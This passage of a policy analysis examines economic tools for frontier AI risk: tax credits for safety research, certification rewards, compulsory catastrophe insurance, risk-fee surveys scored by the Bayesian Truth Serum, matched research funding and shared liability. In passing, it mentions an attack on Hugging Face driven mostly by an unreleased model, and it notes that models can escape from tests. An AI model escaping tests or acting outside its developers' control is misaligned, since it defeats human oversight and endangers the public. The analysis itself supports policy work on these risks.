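If the credit covers all spending, as in Haykel's example, the second developer collects $42.5m for doing $10m more research than the first. If it covers only the increase, the developer that alternates does best. An increase-only credit also gives little incentive for extra research to a developer whose spending is growing anyway. Spending an extra $1m this year earns the developer $250,000, but it also raises next year's baseline, which reduces next year's credit by $250,000. At an interest rate of 5%, the net gain is about $12,000, or 1.2% of the extra spending. A baseline that the developer cannot influence would avoid these problems, but would become outdated as the industry grew.

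### Rewards for buyers and suppliers of certified systems

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, also suggests rewarding customers who choose certified AI services. For example, a business might get a 10% credit on each token it buys (tokens are the small units of text by which developers charge). Certification would cover properties such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, and officials would update the criteria once or twice a year. The credit could also influence foreign developers, who would need certification to compete on price for American customers.

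Such a credit could be a much stronger incentive than a research credit. If a developer sells $10bn of AI services a year, its customers would gain $1bn a year from certification, and they could switch to a certified rival if the developer refused to seek it. But the payment depends on sales, not on the cost or benefit of the safety work. If the developer could earn certification by installing the $200m safeguard, the government would pay five times what the safeguard cost. The credit would also make AI cheaper, which would encourage people to use more of it.

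A tax credit for buyers does little to reduce the risk from models that have no buyers, such as the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. To address that risk, certification would have to cover how a developer tests its unreleased models as well as the safety of the product it sells.

Arbel would also create an "AI Safety Charter" for developers that lead on safety. They would get priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances, access to government data for safety research and simpler regulatory compliance. Simpler compliance could weaken a mandate, because a developer that earned the charter with good research might face less scrutiny of its containment, which requires different skills.

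### Why subsidise research

Research findings spread, so the firm that pays for them gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a $100m project finds a way to cut the yearly risk of a $100bn disaster by a tenth of a percentage point at each of five developers. The project is worth $500m to society in its first year. If each developer has $10bn to lose, the developer that pays for the project saves an expected $10m that year, and its four rivals together save $40m.

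Arbel suggests that patents could help if the inventor had to license its method to rivals at a modest price. But in this example, even if the inventor could charge its rivals everything the method was worth to them, it would get only $50m in total, half the cost of the research. The rivals would pay so little because most of the harm falls on the public. A mandate to use the method would make them willing to pay more, so patents might work better alongside a mandate than as a substitute for one.

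A second argument for subsidies is that regulators don't yet know what to require. Arbel says that AI has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt, and that subsidised research could provide the standards for a later mandate. Courts applying a negligence rule could also use those standards to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

Arbel's historical examples give less support to relying on rewards alone. Volvo gave away the design of the three-point belt in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars. However, a seat belt protects the customer, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people other than the customer. Arbel also cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a case of safety culture developing ahead of regulation, but the institute also relied on compulsory insurance and federal licensing.

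Arbel argued that Washington had little interest in mandates in April 2026, whereas senators could support a tax credit without restricting an American company. Since then, the Hugging Face attack and warnings from AI companies' leaders have increased support for mandates. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that leading senators from both parties were negotiating a duty to take reasonable precautions. The proposal was still unlikely to become law, partly because President Trump suggested that existing powers were adequate.

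The bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also rely on duties and government powers. One would require outside assessments of developers, and another would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills from a wider AI package had cleared a House committee but had not reached a floor vote by mid-September. The package includes federal funding for AI research.

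Tax credits have also had trouble getting through Congress. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation was lobbying Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget package. Congress instead made some general tax breaks permanent. The Joint Economic Committee lists among them one that lets companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately. These tax breaks make safety research cheaper, but also research into more powerful models. A developer that spends fifty times more on capability than on safety would get most of its tax benefit from the capability work.

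### The orphan drug credit

The main precedent for a safety tax credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, generally those that fewer than 200,000 Americans have. The Act originally gave companies a credit for half the cost of these drugs' clinical trials. Arbel notes that regulators approved hundreds of these drugs in the following decades. He argues that large drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed what they spent it on.

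The number of approvals doesn't measure the credit's effect, because medical science also advanced and the Act gave companies a second reward. For seven years after a company wins approval for an orphan drug, regulators will not approve the same drug from a competitor for that disease. This protection increases what the company can earn, while the credit reduces its costs.

In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), the economist Wesley Yin examined how the Orphan Drug Act affected new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. The Act led to a lasting increase in new trials for the more common of these diseases, but only a temporary increase for the rarest. A company that expects few customers has less reason to develop a drug, even if the government pays half the cost of testing it.

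Some of the extra research went into drugs for small groups of patients within a common disease. In *R&D Policy, Agency Costs and Innovation in Personalized Medicine* (2009), Wesley Yin studied how the Act encouraged companies to divide diseases in this way. A company could develop a better drug for patients with a particular genetic type, or it could describe a drug it would have developed anyway more narrowly to qualify for the credit. AI developers could likewise tailor project descriptions to fit a list of subsidised topics.

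Congress later cut the credit from 50% to 25%, starting with the 2018 tax year. A bill introduced in February 2025 would restore the 50% rate (Congress Docket, *Cameron's Law*, 2025). Congress could make a similar cut to a safety credit, which matters for research that takes many years. The ten-year limit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would at least be known in advance.

A safety research credit may also add less than its headline rate. In *United Therapeutics Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (U.S. Tax Court, 2023), some of a drug company's costs qualified for both the orphan drug credit and the general research credit, and the company chose the orphan drug credit for them. *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, puts the general credit at 11.1% to 15.8% of research spending above a baseline. If AI developers had to choose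 between the general credit and a 25% safety credit, the safety credit would add only 9 to 14 percentage points for spending that already qualified for the general credit.

Drugs and AI differ most in what officials can check. A clinical trial has a written plan, enrols patients with a stated disease and ends with data that regulators can examine. Narotzki notes that AI safety research has no such clear endpoint.

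### Relabelling capability work as safety work

Companies may relabel other expenses as research to qualify for a tax break. China cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for qualifying firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales, which was 3% for the largest firms. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues found that many firms reported research spending just above the threshold. These firms also reported unusually low administrative costs, which suggested that they had relabeled some of those costs as research.

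The researchers estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of the research spending that firms reported. Much of the response was therefore real, and their simulations suggested that even modest benefits to other firms would justify the scheme. They also found that a threshold can be more cost-effective than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common. This is a reason to require AI developers to reach a minimum level of safety spending, although one based on the developer's previous year would still have the problems described above.

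AI developers might find relabelling easier than Chinese manufacturers did, because the same research can improve both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it less likely to do something unwanted and also makes it a better product. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined many models' scores on standard tests of ability into a single measure of general capability, then compared it with the models' scores on safety tests. Scores on several popular safety tests, including one of truthfulness, closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore improve its scores on these tests just by building a more capable model.

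Some tests, such as certain measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had little connection with general capability. A subsidy could favour research on problems that persist as models become more capable. This rule would be harder to apply to dangerous knowledge, where more capable models tend to do worse, because research that merely stopped a model getting worse would be valuable but could look like a failure.

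Suppose a developer spends $2bn a year on capability and $40m on safety. By relabelling 2% of its capability spending as safety, it could double its reported safety spending and claim another $10m from a 25% credit. The eight research areas in the Americans for Responsible Innovation memo would make relabelling easier because they include data privacy and how people work with AI, and their breadth means a developer could even claim the whole credit honestly without doing any research on catastrophic risk.

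Arbel acknowledges the problem and says that *Racing to Safety* includes audits and formal attestations to address it. He also argues that cheating would make little sense because AI companies already have ample reason to invest in capability and would not risk their reputations on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into it.

That is a good reply to the worry that a developer would spend money meant for safety on something else. It is less convincing about relabelling, because the developer doesn't need to divert any money. It only has to call work it had already planned "safety research" to collect 25 cents for each dollar it relabels. A dollar spent on new safety research earns the same 25 cents, but the developer pays the other 75.

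Audits can change this calculation if the penalties are high enough. Suppose a developer falsely claims a credit of $10m and auditors catch one false claim in ten. The fine would have to exceed $90m, on top of repaying the credit, to make cheating unprofitable. The standard American civil penalty for tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, or $7.5m here. Bad publicity might cost the developer much more than that. But when research does serve both purposes, it would be hard to prove that a generous description of it was fraud.

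Requiring developers to publish their findings would let outside researchers point out work that had little to do with safety. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, notes that tax measures can use existing audit systems but that AI is hard to define and measure. Both points apply to tax credits. A panel of specialists could approve projects before they began, which would make the credit more like a grant.

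### Can an ordinary credit change a developer's decisions?

Developers have had enough money for safety research. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%. Haykel's group notes that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. A tax credit would increase safety research only if it changed how the company divides its resources.

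The table applies several credit rates to the worked example, treating the $200m safeguard as a research project. The developer expects a benefit of $50m if its beliefs are accurate and $10m if they are not. The 15.8% rate is the top of the range for the general research credit, applied here to all of the spending.

| Credit rate | Developer's share of the $200m | Most it would spend in total, if it sees $10m of benefit | Most it would spend in total, if it sees $50m |
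|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (general research credit) | $168m | $12m | $59m |
| 25% (proposed safety credit) | $150m | $13m | $67m |
| 50% (original orphan drug credit) | $100m | $20m | $100m |
| 98% (matching rate derived earlier) | $4m | $500m | $2.5bn |

No ordinary tax credit rate would persuade the developer to undertake the project, even if it estimated the risk accurately. With a 25% credit, it would still pay $150m for a benefit of at most $50m. A developer that ignored harm to others would therefore claim the credit mainly for research it was already close to funding.

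Some safety research is close to paying for itself. A $100m project that made a model more reliable might bring in $80m of extra sales, and a 25% tax credit would make it profitable. Similarly, Wesley Yin found that the orphan drug incentives had a more lasting effect for diseases with more patients. In AI, the credit would favour research that customers value over research on disasters that would mainly harm other people.

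Scarce computing power weakens the credit further. Suppose a developer could use $40m of computing power either for safety research or to improve a product, and the product would earn it $60m. A 25% credit would give it $10m for choosing safety, so it would do so only if the research were worth at least $50m to the company.

An ordinary credit is also worth nothing to a developer that owes no tax, as is common among fast-growing companies that spend more than they earn. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays the developer in cash, or letting the developer sell it to a company that owes tax.

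Eyal and Arbel's proposed tax penalties could supplement a weak credit. According to Narotzki, they include taking back earlier tax benefits if a developer's system causes a serious failure. But a developer that underestimates the risk of failure would also underestimate its chance of losing those benefits. A tax surcharge for ignoring a safety standard would work better if officials imposed it before any failure, but it would then be a mandate enforced by a tax penalty.

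### How much safety research is worth paying for?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, estimates how much a country should spend to prevent AI from killing everyone. It starts from the $10m that US agencies typically use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

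In the main version of the model, extinction can happen once, at the end of ten years, with a probability of 1% if nobody spends anything on prevention. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. If G is total spending measured in years of GDP, then

risk of extinction = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^G)

In a calculation that ignores future generations, Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, the effectiveness of the spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the simulations and at least 1% in 65%.

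These percentages appear to be too high, because the model compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year. Spending 15.8% of GDP, the model's main result, for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10m.

Charging for all ten years has the same effect on the model's result as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's result for a given risk applies to a risk ten times higher when all ten years are charged.

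| Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk needed, as Jones calculates it | Risk needed if all ten years' costs count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1% |
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

Under the model's main assumptions, a 1% risk would not justify any spending. A higher risk, cheaper prevention or concern for future generations could justify a lot of spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those risks would justify spending 8.3% or 15.8% of GDP a year, but the survey did not ask specifically about the next ten years.

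Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that overconfidence and the wording of questions can distort experts' estimates. He also asks what spending on safety would buy, since many proposed safety measures would change how fast companies develop AI. For comparison, he puts American spending on preventing climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP and investment in AI at about 1%.

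Jones's model covers how much society should spend in total, but not whether the money should go to companies, universities or government laboratories. Jones also assumes that researchers could make good use of very large sums. Even 0.1% of American GDP is about $29bn a year. A government that tried to spend that much quickly would probably raise researchers' salaries and fund weaker projects before it made AI much safer.

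### Paying for research directly

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15m. The project offers researchers grants of up to £1m and access to computing power. Its backers include other governments, charities and companies such as Anthropic.

A grant can pay the whole cost of a project, so it doesn't depend on an AI developer seeing any private benefit. It can also reach universities and charities, which pay little or no corporate tax and would gain little or nothing from an ordinary tax credit. A funder chooses projects before paying for them, whereas a tax authority usually examines claims after the company has spent the money. This makes it harder to relabel other work as safety research, although applicants can still describe their existing interests in the funder's preferred terms.

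A credit can still produce more research than a grant for the same public money if it leads developers to do enough research they would not otherwise have done. Suppose developers claim $40m of research and receive $10m in credits. The credit does better than a $10m grant programme if more than $10m of the claimed research, or a quarter, is genuine and happened because of the credit. If 24% of the claimed spending was relabelled from other activities, as in China, that threshold rises to about a third of the remaining research. The comparison assumes that grants pay only for research that nobody else would have funded, and that research funded by grants and by credits is equally useful.

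Researchers outside the AI companies may also lack access to the most capable models, and some safety problems appear only in those models. A government could require developers to provide this access in return for tax credits or public contracts. Jones asks whether governments should tax the specialised chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Eyal and Arbel would fund the research from tax penalties, but these would raise little money in years when developers complied with the rules.

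Research reduces risk only once developers use it. If a grant-funded team invented the $200m safeguard and gave the design away, the government would still need a subsidy or a mandate to get developers to install it.

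## Compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier developers

A government could require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes and let insurers decide which precautions to reward, instead of choosing safeguards itself. Fuel tank leaks fell faster in Michigan after owners had to buy private insurance, but tank insurers had thousands of claims to learn from. No AI catastrophe has yet produced a claim, and the cover on sale in 2026 is tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe could do.

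### Turning a later loss into a yearly bill

A developer can ignore the risk of a rare disaster for decades, but it must pay an insurance premium every year, and the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of that risk. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout argues that this reduces the most optimistic firm's advantage over its competitors.

Optimistic firms are also the least likely to buy such cover voluntarily. Like the homeowner who underestimated the risk of a flood, they expect a fairly priced policy to pay back much less than it costs. Trout cites this as a reason for a mandate, although most of the evidence of this tendency comes from consumers.

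The argument depends on insurers judging rare risks better than developers do. Trout points out that estimating losses is their business, and that European rules make them hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Insurers' record is mixed. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review found the insurers' figure more accurate. Before September 2001, however, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, and the attacks that month caused $32.5bn of insured losses.

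Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have recognised but miss others. Insurers now know that a model can escape from a test, but they may be as unfamiliar as everyone else with other routes to catastrophe.

### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two ways of writing the law.

| Feature | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most capable models |
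| Harm covered | A wide range, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover them, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure |
| Self-insurance through a subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | High rating required |

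Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Several insurers would compete for customers and data by charging too little, then wait to learn the risk from claims. Waiting is sensible for small accidents, which soon produce claims, but useless for a catastrophe. Insurers would also spread their attention over many customers. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100m get far more scrutiny than smaller ones.

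The ban on self-insurance targets captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Large companies often use them to satisfy insurance requirements. A captive answers to its parent, so it would do little to correct the parent's optimism. This matters because Trout doesn't think the largest technology companies are judgment-proof for insurable losses. He estimates that any company can buy at most about $20bn of cover, and the largest could pay that themselves. For these companies, his case for a mandate rests on competition and their misjudgment of risk.

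Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain if insurance became compulsory. According to a note on Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

### What $2bn of cover would cost and change

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. At that rate, $2bn of cover would cost $120m to $200m a year. This is an extrapolation, because Trout expects insurers to stop offering cover well below $2bn.

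If the yearly risk of losing the full $2bn is 1%, the price is six to ten times the expected payout. Insurers usually aim to pay out about half of their premiums in claims, so the quoted rates would be normal if a full loss happened every 20 to 33 years. The largest developers could afford these rates. Anthropic has reportedly committed more than $50bn a year to computing infrastructure, and a $200m premium is less than 0.4% of that. A start-up with a few million dollars of revenue could not pay, so Trout suggests scaling the required cover to a developer's activity.

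The effect on developers' care is less impressive. In the worked example, a $200m safeguard halves a 1% yearly risk of a $100bn disaster. The table assumes that insurers can observe the safeguard and charge a premium equal to the expected payout. The savings include the developer's own $10bn, which it would still lose in a disaster unless it had full cover.

| Compulsory cover | Premium saved by the safeguard | Total yearly saving, accurate beliefs | Total yearly saving, developer that perceives a fifth of the risk reduction |
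|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | $50m | $10m |
| $2bn | $10m | $60m | $20m |
| $20bn | $100m | $150m | $110m |
| $100bn | $500m | $500m | $500m |

Compulsory cover narrows the gap between accurate and optimistic developers, but requiring $2bn of cover is too little to make either buy the safeguard. The optimistic developer would buy it only if required to hold about $38bn of cover, nearly twice what Trout thinks the market can provide. Even if insurers charged 6% to 10% of the amount covered and halved the price for developers with the safeguard, a developer with $2bn of cover would save only $60m to $100m in premiums by buying it.

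A $2bn mandate would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's power to refuse cover. If the law forbids a developer to operate without cover, and the insurer won't provide it without the safeguard, the developer must install the safeguard to operate. The mandate then resembles a safety rule written by the insurer.

### The case for an industry mutual

If insurers refused to offer $2bn of cover, the narrow mandate would stop frontier development. Trout suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators eventually did. If developers could not agree, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

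Trout prefers the mutual partly because its members would keep any surplus and so gain from preventing accidents. They could lend it engineers who understand the technology, and they would elect its board, which would give each developer some influence over its rivals' precautions. A single insurer would also have more reason to pay for safety research, since no competitor could use the results to win its customers. Trout says nearly all the prominent cases of insurers regulating successfully involve mutuals.

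The drawback is that developers would own the mutual, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. With $2bn of cover, the safeguard in the example saves the mutual and the developer a combined $60m a year, much less than it costs. The members as a group would gain from requiring the safeguard only if they expected a disaster to cost the industry at least another $28bn in lost business.

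Trout plausibly argues that an accident like Three Mile Island could turn the public against every AI developer, including the careful ones. A mutual insurer owned by developers who all underestimated the risk might still charge too little to cover it. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial rating to help it resist pressure to undercharge, so it would still depend on outside supervision.

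### The objection from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. According to Trout, they argue that cyber insurers have had trouble pricing each company's security and rely heavily on simpler facts such as its size and industry. They expect the problem to be worse for AI, which is newer and changes faster.

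Trout accepts that pricing will be difficult but argues that insurers can require a precaution without measuring exactly how much it helps. Cyber insurers, for instance, often require customers to use two-factor authentication. He adds that premiums based on size would still discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity, and that a government agency would struggle with the same uncertainty.

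His point about size shows an advantage of insurance over subsidizing the safeguard, because the subsidy leaves too many risky projects in business. But a premium based only on size doesn't reward a developer for taking care. Requiring precautions solves this problem only if the insurer knows which precautions work, and for some AI risks nobody knows which ones do.

Cyber insurers' profits don't show that they make their customers safer, because insurers can profit just by charging enough. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world, claims came to only 32.4% of American cyber premiums, so insurers had evidently charged enough overall.

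Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers sometimes hired lawyers who helped customers bury damaging information after a breach. This reduces liability but not the danger. Trout calls this the most severe way insurance can fail as regulation. He recommends strict liability, under which a developer gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer might resist better safety standards, since courts could then expect more of all its customers.

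### The insurance market in late 2026

Developers could not have complied with a $2bn mandate in late 2026. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, Munich Re offered at most $50m of cover for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, which insures AI risks, said that the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that cover on that scale did not exist.

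Anthropic warns investors of the same gap that insurers describe. In its prospectus, as quoted by the National Law Review, it says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

Ordinary business policies may also come to cover less AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard insurance wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and was considering others for AI agents. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a count cited by Bloomberg Law. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it, but few had been added to customers' policies.

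The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of AI cover is still "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Policies written for AI are clearer but can be narrow. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. Either restriction might have ruled out a claim for the July attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model.

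Insurance can have some influence on developers even when coverage limits are low. Insurers often test a model before covering it, which amounts to a limited audit. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could refuse to cover executives against personal claims over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting it.

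### A government fee for losses nobody can insure

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions for insuring a risk, including that the insurer can assess it and knows the most it could lose. The worst AI disasters meet neither of these conditions. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government take on liability for such disasters and make developers pay for the protection.

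Any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would use some of the money to match what developers spend on safety research. The proposal combines a mandate to join, a charge on risk and a subsidy for research. Because human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, Trout describes the fee for that risk as in effect a corrective tax.

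A fee on training would cover models that a developer never releases, which a charge on sales would miss. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer's algorithms use it. But if two developers used the same amount of computing power, the one with better safeguards could pay just as much as the other. Trout criticises a similar fault in the fees that nuclear operators once paid the government. Those fees depended on a reactor's power output and gave operators little reason to run it more carefully. To avoid this fault, officials would have to estimate each developer's risk separately.

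### How the survey rewards honest answers

Trout would have a government agency estimate the damage from each kind of disaster and use a regular survey to estimate its probability. The respondents would include independent experts and the developers. Developers could share what they know about the level of risk without revealing how their systems work.

The difficulty is to reward good answers when no disaster may ever show who was right. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method published by the psychologist Drazen Prelec in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method pays more for answers that prove more common than people predicted:

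score = ln(share of people who gave the answer ÷ average share that people predicted)

The average is a geometric mean, and experts receive a separate payment for accurate predictions. Honest answers earn more because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen alarming evidence expects many colleagues to have seen it too, and expects the rest to underestimate how many have.

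Suppose the survey asks whether a model's yearly risk of disaster is above 1%. The evidence will alarm 60% of experts if the true answer is yes and 20% if it is no, and all the experts initially think both answers are equally likely. An alarmed expert will predict that half of the group will say yes, while a reassured expert will predict that a third will. If everyone else is honest, each expert can expect the following scores.

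| What the expert has seen | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Reassuring evidence | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do best by telling the truth, but a developer also has to pay the fee. If the fee for a $100bn disaster were based on the average of 50 estimates, a developer could save $20m a year by lowering its own estimate from 1% to zero.

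Trout suggests paying much more for the survey or ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee. Ignoring the answer removes the reason to understate the risk, but a developer could then exaggerate it to raise its rivals' fees. He would also make sure independent experts greatly outnumbered developers, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. He would ban participants from polling experts just before the survey, because the method relies on participants predicting the answers from their own knowledge.

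These defences protect against dishonest reports, but the fee would still be wrong if most experts sincerely reported the same mistaken belief. Experts also disagree widely about AI. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, one in ten respondents put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 25% or more, at least five times the median estimate. A fee based on the mean answer could therefore be much higher than one based on the median.

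Trout says that existing studies support the method but that it needs more testing. *Seeking Mechanism Designer for Research into Internalizing*, a call for collaborators on the idea, describes it as the "current best guess".

### Matching developers' research money

Trout would distribute research grants through quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects with more contributors:

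project's total funding = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

If five developers each gave $4m, the project would receive $100m, of which the government would pay $80m. If one developer gave $20m alone, the government would add nothing. The formula therefore favors research that several developers find useful. When five give equal amounts, one more dollar from any of them adds about five dollars to the project, which makes up for each developer getting only a fifth of the industry's benefit.

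The fee gives developers a reason to contribute. A method that cut the yearly risk of a $100bn disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would save each developer $100m a year in fees. Without the fee, a developer with $10bn to lose would reduce its expected losses by only $10m a year.

The formula is easy to abuse, though. A developer could divide $20m equally among five companies that it secretly controlled and collect $80m of public money. Trout acknowledges that the scheme needs protection against such fraud, but he expects the projects to need little vetting. That seems optimistic, because developers could also use the matched money for research that mainly improved their products.

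### Making rivals pay the remaining damages

Friedman proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. A formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue would set each developer's share. He calls this shared residual liability and hopes it would lead developers to monitor one another.

Suppose five developers each have $10bn. The safeguard would still save the developer that installs it only $50m a year, but it would also save the other four a total of $200m in expected payments. The five would together save $250m from a $200m safeguard, so the other four could profit by helping to pay for it. Friedman expects developers to make such safety agreements, and suggests exempting them from competition law if necessary.

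The bargain depends on what the developers believe. If all five perceive only a fifth of the true reduction in risk, they expect to gain $50m between them and won't pay for the safeguard. Each rival may also hope the others will pay.

Trout doubts that the threat of having to pay after an accident would be enough. American nuclear operators have had to share the cost of one another's accidents since 1975, but they created a mutual insurer and an effective system of self-regulation only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. The accident alone could explain the change, so the history doesn't show how much the premiums mattered.

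Sharing the cost could also make a developer less careful. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer responsible for the harm pay everything it can before its rivals pay anything. He would allow exceptions, for instance if bankruptcy might pass the developer's technology to a less scrupulous owner. Its rivals could then lend it the money, which would preserve some of its incentive to take care.

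### Damages for near misses

A developer can't pay for the worst catastrophes, but it can pay for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award extra damages in such cases to reflect the larger risk the developer took.

This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $100bn disaster, damages of $100m each would cover the risk. If there were only ten, damages would have to be $10bn each, which is everything the developer in the example owns. Weil says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve systems before release.

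Frequent near misses would help to correct a developer's mistaken beliefs about risk. If there were about 1,000 near misses for every disaster, a developer with a 1% yearly risk of disaster would have about ten a year and would soon notice the bills. If there were only about ten for every disaster, the same developer would have about one a decade and could go on underestimating the danger for years.

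Trout objects that courts have never used punitive damages in this way and that doing so might be unconstitutional. He expects courts' estimates of the larger risk to be inconsistent. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a court would have had to estimate how likely the same failure was to cause far greater harm. Trout also thinks some companies would rather invest in lawyers than in safety. Heavy damages could discourage companies from looking for near misses, too. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because it searched its records.

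### Government backstops

Some people in the AI and insurance industries want the American government to pay for losses above a certain level. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) both recommend a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. A cap on their losses might make insurers more willing to cover the first part of the damage and less likely to withdraw suddenly after an accident.

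A free government backstop would be a subsidy for taking risks. Suppose a developer has $2bn of private cover and the government promises to pay the other $98bn of a $100bn disaster. The developer no longer risks losing its own $10bn, so the safeguard saves it $10m a year instead of $60m. If the government charged a fair price for its share, the saving would be $500m. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state support could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and that countries might compete to offer the weakest rules.

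Refusing to create a backstop wouldn't remove this subsidy entirely. Trout points out that governments can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse, so they already carry some of the risk. A formal scheme at least lets them ask for something in return, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests security rules, transparency requirements or contributions from developers. It also notes that Price-Anderson has earned the American government a modest surplus, but a surplus in years without a catastrophe doesn't show that the fees were high enough to cover one.

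On MATS's *Cristian Trout*, a page for prospective researchers, Trout calls pricing the risk "the critical challenge" in designing a good backstop. One alternative he mentions is to require security measures instead of trying to set accurate prices. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the government improve the estimates by asking insurers how much a hypothetical AI disaster would cost them, as America's terrorism insurance programme does for attacks. The answers would help the government judge how large the losses might be, but to set a fair price it would also need to know how likely they are.

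## Safety plans and audits required by law

Compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes is still a proposal, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already require frontier developers to plan for severe failures and disclose some of what they find. These laws will do little to correct misjudged risk if each developer can rely on its own estimate. The three American laws largely allow this, but the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules, can overrule the developer.

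### What the four laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said the new one focused on transparency rather than liability (Fortune, 2025).

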